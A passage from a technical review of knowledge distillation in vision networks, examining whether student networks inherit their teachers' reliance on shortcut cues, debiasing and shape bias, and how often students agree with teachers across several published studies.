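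The experiment gives SubDistill and the other layer-matching methods an advantage, because Chormai and colleagues used validation photographs with random digits to choose the weight on the layer losses. Someone who didn't know about the digits couldn't do that, and output matching has no such weight to adjust. The study also has no independent students, so it can't show whether output matching reduced reliance on the digit a little or not at all.

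### A clean teacher for medical images

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, did include independent students. They were concerned about shortcuts, which are accidental cues that a network learns to rely on. For example, a network trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays may learn to recognize the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment, and then miss untreated patients.

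They fine-tuned a teacher on 20% of the training images and trained the student on the other 80%, in which they had planted a shortcut. In one version they added faint random noise to the images of diseased patients. In the others they added a small square in either a fixed or a random place. The student learned from the true labels and the teacher's output. It also matched the teacher at intermediate layers, where small classifiers called probes predicted the disease from each layer's features.

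Boland and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut by comparing how often a network detected the disease in images with the shortcut and in images without it. A difference of 0 means that the shortcut had no effect on detection. A difference of 1 means that the network found every case with the shortcut and missed every case without it. These are the results for ResNet-18 when the shortcut predicted the disease perfectly in the student's images:

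| Images and shortcut | Trained on clean images | No teacher | Teacher's output only | Output and five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, noise | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Chest X-rays, fixed square | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Chest X-rays, random square | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Skin lesions, noise | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Skin lesions, fixed square | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

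The table omits the random square on skin lesions because the paper gives the same output-only figure and margin of error for it as for X-rays, which may be a copying error.

Matching only the teacher's output reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut, so the student inherited some of the teacher's insensitivity to it. But most of the reliance remained in every case except the random square. Matching the intermediate layers as well removed nearly all of it in every case except noise on X-rays. Matching all 17 layers worked about as well as matching five.

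These students also did well on images without the shortcut. On clean X-rays, Boland and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.74 to 0.76 for the students and 0.75 for a network trained on clean images. The AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. The students had therefore learned something about the disease and hadn't merely stopped responding to the shortcut.

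In one control, Boland and colleagues removed the teacher and trained the student's intermediate probes to make predictions as uncertain as possible. They reasoned that a network relying on a shortcut becomes confident too early. Reliance on the fixed square in X-rays fell to 0.11, compared with 0.08 with the clean teacher. Reliance on noise fell to 0.35 on X-rays and 0.04 on skin lesions, slightly lower than with the teacher. Most of the reduction in these cases could therefore come from limiting the student's early confidence rather than from the teacher.

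The clean teacher had a clearer effect on what the student learned instead. On test X-rays with the fixed square, the AUC was 0.75 with the clean teacher, 0.68 with the unsure probes and 0.66 with a teacher trained only on ImageNet. Training on general photographs was therefore not a good substitute for training on a small number of clean medical images.

Some contamination of the teacher's training images was acceptable, but how much depended on the shortcut. Boland and colleagues planted the shortcut in 5%, 10% or 15% of the diseased images used to train the teacher. Students still ignored the random square at 15%, but noise and the fixed square already caused problems at 5%. Apparently, once a teacher has learned even a little of an easy shortcut, training from it no longer prevents the student from learning that shortcut too.

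In most of these tests, Boland and colleagues used an unbiased validation set to help decide when to stop training. They also tested the method without such a set, on synthetic brain scans with subtle structural distortions. The student again relied less on the misleading cue than a network trained without a teacher did, but more than one trained on unbiased scans.

### Debiased teachers and existing datasets

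*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) uses two image datasets with known misleading cues. In CelebA, the task is to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the misleading cue is gender. Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell land birds from water birds, but a network can do fairly well by using the background.

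They compared ordinary training with three debiasing methods, which reduce reliance on such cues. One changes the loss to make networks less likely to rely on the easiest cue. Another retrains only the last layer on a set in which all groups are equally common. The third uses a biased network to select images to show the new network more often. They used five sizes of ResNet, from 18 to 152 layers, and five sizes of vision transformer, and ran every experiment three times.

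Cheng and colleagues divided the test images into groups, such as land birds on water, and measured accuracy on the worst group. Debiasing aims to bring worst-group accuracy close to overall accuracy. For images, they report that distillation did not fully preserve the teacher's debiasing, but preserved more of it when teacher and student were similar in size. On language tasks, students were also less robust than their teachers, but students trained with and without a teacher usually differed by at most a point in accuracy on the hardest examples.

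The comparison with independent students, which used the same debiasing methods, better isolates the effect of distillation. The distilled students did worse on the worst group of images in 13 of the 15 combinations of teacher and student size. The average loss was about 2 points. It reached 7.5 points with the second-largest teacher and the smallest student, but was only 1.9 points with the largest teacher, so the loss didn't grow steadily with the difference in size. Where the study gives overall accuracy, distillation raised it by 0.4 to 2.5 points, so checking only overall accuracy would miss the harm to the worst group.

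Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Better data:** for images, they trained on sets in which every group was equally common.
- **Distillation in steps:** each network taught the next smaller one, until they reached the size they wanted.
- **Starting from the teacher's weights:** a smaller student began with a copy of the teacher's first few layers.

They report the gains only as averages over images and language. The "spurious gap" is the difference between accuracy on ordinary test examples and accuracy on the hard ones:

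| Method | Difference in spurious gap, teacher and student | Difference in spurious gap, independent and distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Better data | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Distillation in steps | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Teacher's weights | 11.5 | 2.0 |

The sizes of the values in the middle column are hard to trust. With ordinary distillation, teachers and students differed by 5.1 points on ordinary examples and 7.3 on hard ones. If teachers were better on both, as Cheng and colleagues say, the gap should have changed by about 2 points between the two sets, not 12.7. The ranking of the remedies is more believable because it is the same in both columns.

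Balancing the data worked best, probably because it removed the background cue and not because the student learned more from its teacher. If land birds appear equally often on land and water, the background no longer predicts the class, so using it wouldn't help even a student trained without a teacher.

### Reliance and avoidance

The student picked up almost all of its teacher's reliance on the box, while the output-matching students of teachers that ignored digits followed the digits anyway. Students therefore seem to inherit a teacher's reliance on a shortcut more readily than its avoidance of one, but the comparison isn't fair because the students' own training images favoured the shortcut in both cases. A student that had learned nothing about its teacher's preferences could have produced both results.

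Wu and colleagues' experiment with strings of binary digits suggests that a student trained to match its teacher's outputs can also learn to avoid a shortcut, provided that some of the training examples can't be solved with it. Their teacher had learned a difficult rule, and some of the student's strings also contained an easy cue that gave the same answer. Students still learned the difficult rule unless every string contained the cue, though they learned it more slowly as the cue became more common.

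A fair test would train two students on the same photographs with random digits, one with a teacher that relies on the digit and the other with a teacher that ignores it. The first teacher's answers would follow the digit even when it didn't match the bird, so using the digit would greatly help the first student match its teacher but wouldn't help the second. If the digit instead matched the bird in every photograph, the two teachers would give almost the same answers and both students would probably rely on the digit. None of the planted-cue experiments included this comparison. Until one does, it is safer to say that students use an easy shortcut when it predicts the teacher's answers, whether or not the teacher uses it.

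### What planted cues leave open about shape and texture

Avoiding texture differs somewhat from avoiding a digit. The teachers in the wading-bird experiment never had a reason to use the digits, whereas a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images has learned not to depend on a cue that normally works. Texture is also real evidence about an object, so a student that recognizes a cat by its fur isn't making the same kind of mistake as one that reads the digit, and using texture may improve its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

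The planted cues are also unusually easy to learn. A box in a fixed position is much easier to learn than the appearance of a dog, so networks rely on it almost regardless of their teacher. Texture may be easier to learn than shape, but probably by a smaller margin, so the teacher could have more influence. A digit that always matches the class also gives the student none of the variation in cue strength found in natural photographs. The failure of output matching with digits therefore doesn't rule out the modest transfer of shape bias between convolutional networks.

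The results for intermediate layers don't carry over directly either. Boland and colleagues' students matched the teacher at several depths and at the output. The feature-matching students of the stylized ResNet-50 copied only one middle layer and gained almost no shape bias. The medical results are a reason to repeat the stylized experiment with more layers, but they aren't enough to predict the outcome. Printing a different surface pattern on the objects in each class, without changing their outlines or backgrounds, would imitate texture more closely. An experimenter could then vary how clearly the pattern showed and how often it matched the class, which is difficult to do with real fur.

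## Comparisons of student and teacher predictions

Output matching rewards a student for reproducing its teacher's answers, but in the main published comparisons, most distilled students still disagree with their teachers on between 10% and 25% of ordinary test photographs. Students trained without the teacher often disagree with it only slightly more often.

### Students with the capacity to match

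Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the teacher's. They measured fidelity mainly by how often the student and teacher agreed on test images. Their students learned from the teacher's outputs instead of true labels. Many had the same architecture as the teacher, so they could match its predictions perfectly if they learned the same weights.

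Distillation worked as expected on an easy task, classifying handwritten digits. The teacher, a small convolutional network trained on only 200 digits, was 84% to 86% accurate. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 other handwritten characters, and agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test digits. Since the teacher got about 15% of the test digits wrong, the student must have copied nearly all of its errors, and kappa can't be much below 0.96.

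Photographs gave lower figures. Some of the teachers below are ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions are averaged:

| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Agreement on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with synthetic images | One ResNet-56 | ResNet-56 | Below 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Five ResNet-56s | ResNet-56 | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 with blended images | Five ResNet-56s | ResNet-56 | 86% |
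| ImageNet | One ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | Three ResNet-50s | ResNet-50 | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | Five ResNet-50s | ResNet-50 | 88.4% |

Agreement rises with accuracy, so Stanton and colleagues compared these figures with those for a student distilled in the same way from a different teacher. This baseline is stricter than an ordinary independent student because it also controls for the general effects of distillation. On CIFAR-100, the other teacher's students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Most of the agreement in the table may therefore depend little on the particular teacher.

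Students that matched their teachers more closely weren't always more accurate. When the teacher and student were both ResNet-56 networks, adding synthetic training images raised their agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. Without those images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, adding the images raised both agreement and accuracy.

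### Why the students fell short

A lack of capacity can't explain why a student with its teacher's architecture fails to match the teacher's predictions. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only 2 to 3 percentage points, and VGG networks did no better than ResNets.

Another possibility is that the training images didn't contain enough information to identify the teacher's function. In the linear theory, a student recovers its teacher if its training images are numerous and varied enough. Stanton and colleagues tried many kinds of altered images, but the best raised agreement only to 86%. They also trained a teacher on half of CIFAR-100. Students distilled on the other half agreed with the teacher more often than students distilled on the teacher's half, but were less accurate. Students distilled on both halves agreed with it most, but still only about 85% of the time.

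The main problem was that students didn't match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. They came close with lightly altered training images, but when 50,000 synthetic images were added, a ResNet-56 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 95% of the distillation images. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, agreement was about 60%. Yet students trained on those heavily altered images matched the teacher better on test images than students trained on several easier sets. More varied images give the student more information about the teacher but are harder to fit.

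Longer training increased agreement slowly. In a simplified experiment with ResNet-20s, the student and teacher agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a weighted average of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the average, the trained student still disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The student was therefore able to represent the teacher's function, but ordinary training from random weights didn't achieve this.

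Giving the student the teacher's *initial* weights had no such effect. Over ten runs, agreement on test images was 77.1% with shared initial weights and 77.2% without them, though the internal features became very slightly more alike. Some theoretical work suggests that shared initial weights help a student inherit its teacher's tendencies, but any such effect was too small to see in these predictions.

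These results mean we can't assume that a student shares its teacher's shape bias just because it was trained to copy the teacher, but they don't show that the two use different cues. Two independently trained ResNets can both be biased toward texture and still classify many photographs differently, particularly those near the border between classes. Nagarajan and colleagues found that students can exaggerate their teachers' low confidence, which could also move predictions across that border without a change in cues.

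### A convolutional teacher and a transformer student

Agreement has also been measured for a student and teacher with very different architectures. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) introduced DeiT, a family of transformers, in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*. Naseer and colleagues later used DeiT for their shape-token experiment. Its usual teacher is RegNetY, a large convolutional network. The student learns from the true label and the teacher's top choice for each image, rather than from soft labels.

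Touvron and colleagues reported how often pairs of classifiers gave different answers on ImageNet. The last column gives each network's error rate, and the teacher's was 17.1%:

| Network | Differs from teacher | Differs from undistilled DeiT | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled DeiT | 13.3% | | 18.2% |
| Distilled DeiT, class token | 11.2% | 10.9% | 17.0% |
| Distilled DeiT, distillation token | 10.0% | 11.0% | 16.9% |
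| Distilled DeiT, both tokens | 10.2% | 10.7% | 16.6% |

Distillation reduced disagreement with the teacher from 13.3% to 10.2%. Predictions from the distillation token matched the teacher's more often than those from the class token did, as one would expect from its training. But the distilled network's predictions still matched those of a DeiT trained without distillation about as often as they matched the teacher's.

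Better accuracy could account for about half of the 3.1-point reduction in disagreement. The distilled DeiT's error rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, and if the model had corrected that many answers on images the teacher gets right, disagreement would have fallen by the same amount. Any competent teacher might have produced some of the remaining reduction. The table has no DeiT distilled from a different teacher, so it doesn't separate the influence of this RegNetY from that of convolutional networks in general.

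Agreement rates can be misleading when compared across studies. The undistilled DeiT agreed with RegNetY on 86.7% of images, although neither was distilled from the other, while Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-50 agreed with its own teacher on only 85.5%. DeiT and RegNetY are each right on about 82% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 75% for the ResNet-50 and its teacher, so there are fewer images on which they can disagree.

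### What the disagreement rates imply about errors

Touvron and colleagues didn't report kappa, but the rates in their table limit its possible values. The limits below were calculated from those rates for this report.

Kappa can be written as

κ = 1 − x / (1 − expected)

where x is the share of images on which exactly one of the two classifiers is right, and "expected" is the overlap that chance predicts from their accuracies. Whenever exactly one is right, the two have given different labels, so x can't exceed their disagreement rate. This gives the lowest possible kappa. The highest depends on the gap in accuracy, which, as Klein and colleagues point out, prevents a high kappa when it is large. Here it is small:

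| Pair | Disagreement | Expected overlap | Lowest possible kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and undistilled DeiT | 13.3% | 0.709 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Teacher and distilled DeiT | 10.2% | 0.720 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The lower limit on kappa rises from 0.54 to 0.64, but kappa itself may not have risen, because the two ranges overlap almost completely. Calculating kappa exactly would require knowing how often both networks were wrong but chose different labels, since those images count as disagreements but don't lower kappa.

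Suppose the teacher and the undistilled DeiT gave different wrong labels to 5% of images, and the teacher and the distilled DeiT did so for 2%. Exactly one network would then be right on 8.3% of images in the first pair and 8.2% in the second, and kappa would be about 0.71 for both pairs. Distillation would have taught the student to choose the same wrong labels as the teacher without making it err on more of the images the teacher gets wrong.

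If each pair instead gave different labels to 30% of the images both got wrong, kappa would be 0.68 without distillation and 0.78 with it. Touvron and colleagues released their models, so anyone could find the actual percentage by counting how many of those images received different labels.

### The teacher's right and wrong answers

A more recent study, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), did separate the images that the teacher gets right from those it gets wrong. It compared students with their teachers on images, sound and text, and its 2026 revision covers more than 4,000 trained networks. For most combinations of dataset and architecture, the study used three teachers, with ten students per teacher in each setting, which is far more repetition than in the studies of shape bias.

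The paper compares distilled students with two controls. One was an independent student, which started from the same weights as the teacher in the experiments where the two had identical architectures. The other was a student trained with equal probabilities for every class in place of the teacher's output. The paper calls this "random control distillation", although it involves no random network. It is equivalent to label smoothing, a common technique that softens the true labels without using a teacher.

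The figures below are disagreement with the first teacher on test images, averaged over ten students. SVHN is a collection of house-number digits. The distilled students had a weight of 0.9 on the teacher, and the uniform-target students had a weight of 0.1 on the uniform target:

| Dataset and networks | Independent | Distilled | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
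| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 → ResNet-50 | 15.3% | 15.1% | 19.0% |
| Same, with strong data augmentation | 19.6% | 13.6% | 19.5% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 49.8% | 49.7% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 26.4% | 23.5% | 25.9% |

Distillation made almost no difference in three of the five rows, probably because the teachers had fitted their training images too well. The ordinary TinyImageNet teacher classified 99.98% of them correctly with very high confidence. Mason-Williams and colleagues also used a temperature of 1 in these experiments, so the teacher's soft labels were almost the same as the true labels. The teacher trained with strong augmentation had a training accuracy of only 84%, so its outputs contained information that the labels didn't, and disagreement fell by six points.

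Mason-Williams and colleagues also report that higher temperatures reduced the similarity between student and teacher. This seems to contradict Stanton and colleagues, who found better agreement at temperature 4 than at 1. The difference may come from the loss functions. As written in the paper, the loss used by Mason-Williams and colleagues lacks the usual factor of T², so raising the temperature also weakens the teacher's influence on training.

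Whenever distillation clearly made students more like their teachers, student-teacher agreement rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on inputs it got right. For the strongly augmented TinyImageNet networks, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points over the best control on the teacher's errors, and by far less on its correct answers. ImageNet showed the same pattern, although the published significance tests there appear to cover only one teacher. In a small text model, agreement rose by about 10 points on the teacher's wrong answers and just over 2 on its right ones.

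Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation transfers errors disproportionately. This is correct in percentage points, but agreement on the teacher's errors also has more room to rise. Suppose an independent student agrees with the teacher on 90% of the images the teacher gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. If distillation removes a quarter of the disagreements in each group, agreement rises by 2.5 points in the first and 10 in the second. This would count as disproportionate transfer even though disagreement fell by the same proportion in both groups. Comparing the shares of disagreement removed would be a fairer test of whether distillation favors errors.

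The larger gain on wrong answers is still good evidence that students inherit errors. Training on true labels can teach a student the teacher's correct answers, but it makes the student less likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

A rough breakdown of the errors for the augmented TinyImageNet networks assumes that the 12-point gain also holds against the independent students. The teacher gets about 361 of every 1,000 test images wrong, so a 12-point gain means that the student gives the teacher's wrong label on 43 more images. Total agreement rose by 60 images, so the number that both networks get right rose by 17. The student gets only 2 more images right overall, so the number that both get wrong must have risen by 15.

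The other 28 of the 43 images therefore involve a change of wrong label, not a new shared error. Kappa would rise by about 0.07, or by about 0.05 if the gain were 13 points instead of 12, so the size of the rise depends heavily on rounding. With either figure, this student seems to have learned its teacher's particular wrong labels more than which images its teacher gets right or wrong, and kappa reflects little of this similarity.

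The uniform target is a weak control for this result because it contains no information about which classes resemble one another. Any well-trained teacher might lead a student to confuse an ambiguous cat with a fox. A comparison with a student of a second, independently trained teacher, like the baseline in Stanton and colleagues' study, would show how many of the shared wrong labels came from this particular teacher.

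### Agreement on altered images

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Ojha and colleagues also found that distillation barely changed agreement. They then tested the same networks on five kinds of altered image that neither teacher nor student had trained on. The first table is for a VGG-19 teaching a ResNet-18, averaged over two students per method:

| Test images | Independent | Output matching | Hint | CRD |
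|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.6% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 78.4% |
| Sketches | 33.6% | 37.6% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| Stylized | 21.7% | 28.8% | 27.2% | 30.8% |
| Edges | 26.3% | 31.3% | 29.7% | 35.0% |
| Silhouettes | 12.8% | 31.3% | 10.0% | 37.8% |
| Cue conflict | 22.8% | 29.3% | 27.7% | 30.9% |

The second is for the transformer Swin-Base teaching the smaller Swin-Tiny:

| Test images | Independent | Output matching | Hint | CRD |
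|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 88.8% | 89.4% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Sketches | 51.4% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| Stylized | 33.8% | 38.4% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| Edges | 50.0% | 57.8% | 54.4% | 50.6% |
| Silhouettes | 22.5% | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.3% |
| Cue conflict | 37.3% | 42.6% | 38.5% | 39.2% |

The increase of about 18 points on silhouettes with output matching is the least reliable figure. The table gives the same score and error bar for edges as for silhouettes, which may be a copying error, and the paper's text reports the jump from 12% to over 30% for edges, not silhouettes. Both sets are also small, with 160 images each. The gains on sketches, stylized images and cue-conflict images are smaller but more consistent.

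Agreement rises on unfamiliar images but hardly changes on familiar ones. Ojha and colleagues suggest that this is because it has more room to rise on unfamiliar images. For the ResNet-18, this explains most of the difference. Output matching removed about 7% of the disagreements on ordinary photographs and 8% of those on cue-conflict images. For CRD, both figures are about 11%.

Output matching removed about 5% of Swin-Tiny's disagreements with its teacher on ordinary photographs, but 9% on cue-conflict images and 11% on sketches. For this student, then, the fact that agreement had more room to rise on unfamiliar images can't fully explain why it rose more there. The pattern fits the idea that true labels already determine most answers on ordinary photographs. On unfamiliar images, the answers depend more on how each network generalizes, so a teacher's influence is more likely to show.

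None of these figures is corrected for accuracy, and Ojha and colleagues don't list accuracies for the altered images, so some of the extra agreement may come simply from more correct answers. Agreement can also rise if both networks overuse the same label, as some networks did on line drawings in Qian and colleagues' study.

The cue-conflict figures are the most relevant to shape bias, but they don't show which cue produced the extra matching answers. VGG networks and ResNets usually favour texture, so the ResNet-18 may well have come to agree with its teacher more often by following the same textures.

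Kappa between a distilled student and its teacher on these images would show whether they follow shape on the same pictures. A brief literature search found no study that reports it. The calculation would be easy because the networks and images already exist, but it would need several students and a comparison with independent ones. Geirhos and colleagues found a kappa of 0.711 without any distillation, which leaves little room for an increase. With 1,200 conflict images, the margin of error on each kappa would be about ±0.06, so an effect as small as the one estimated for TinyImageNet would be hard to detect with a single pair of students.
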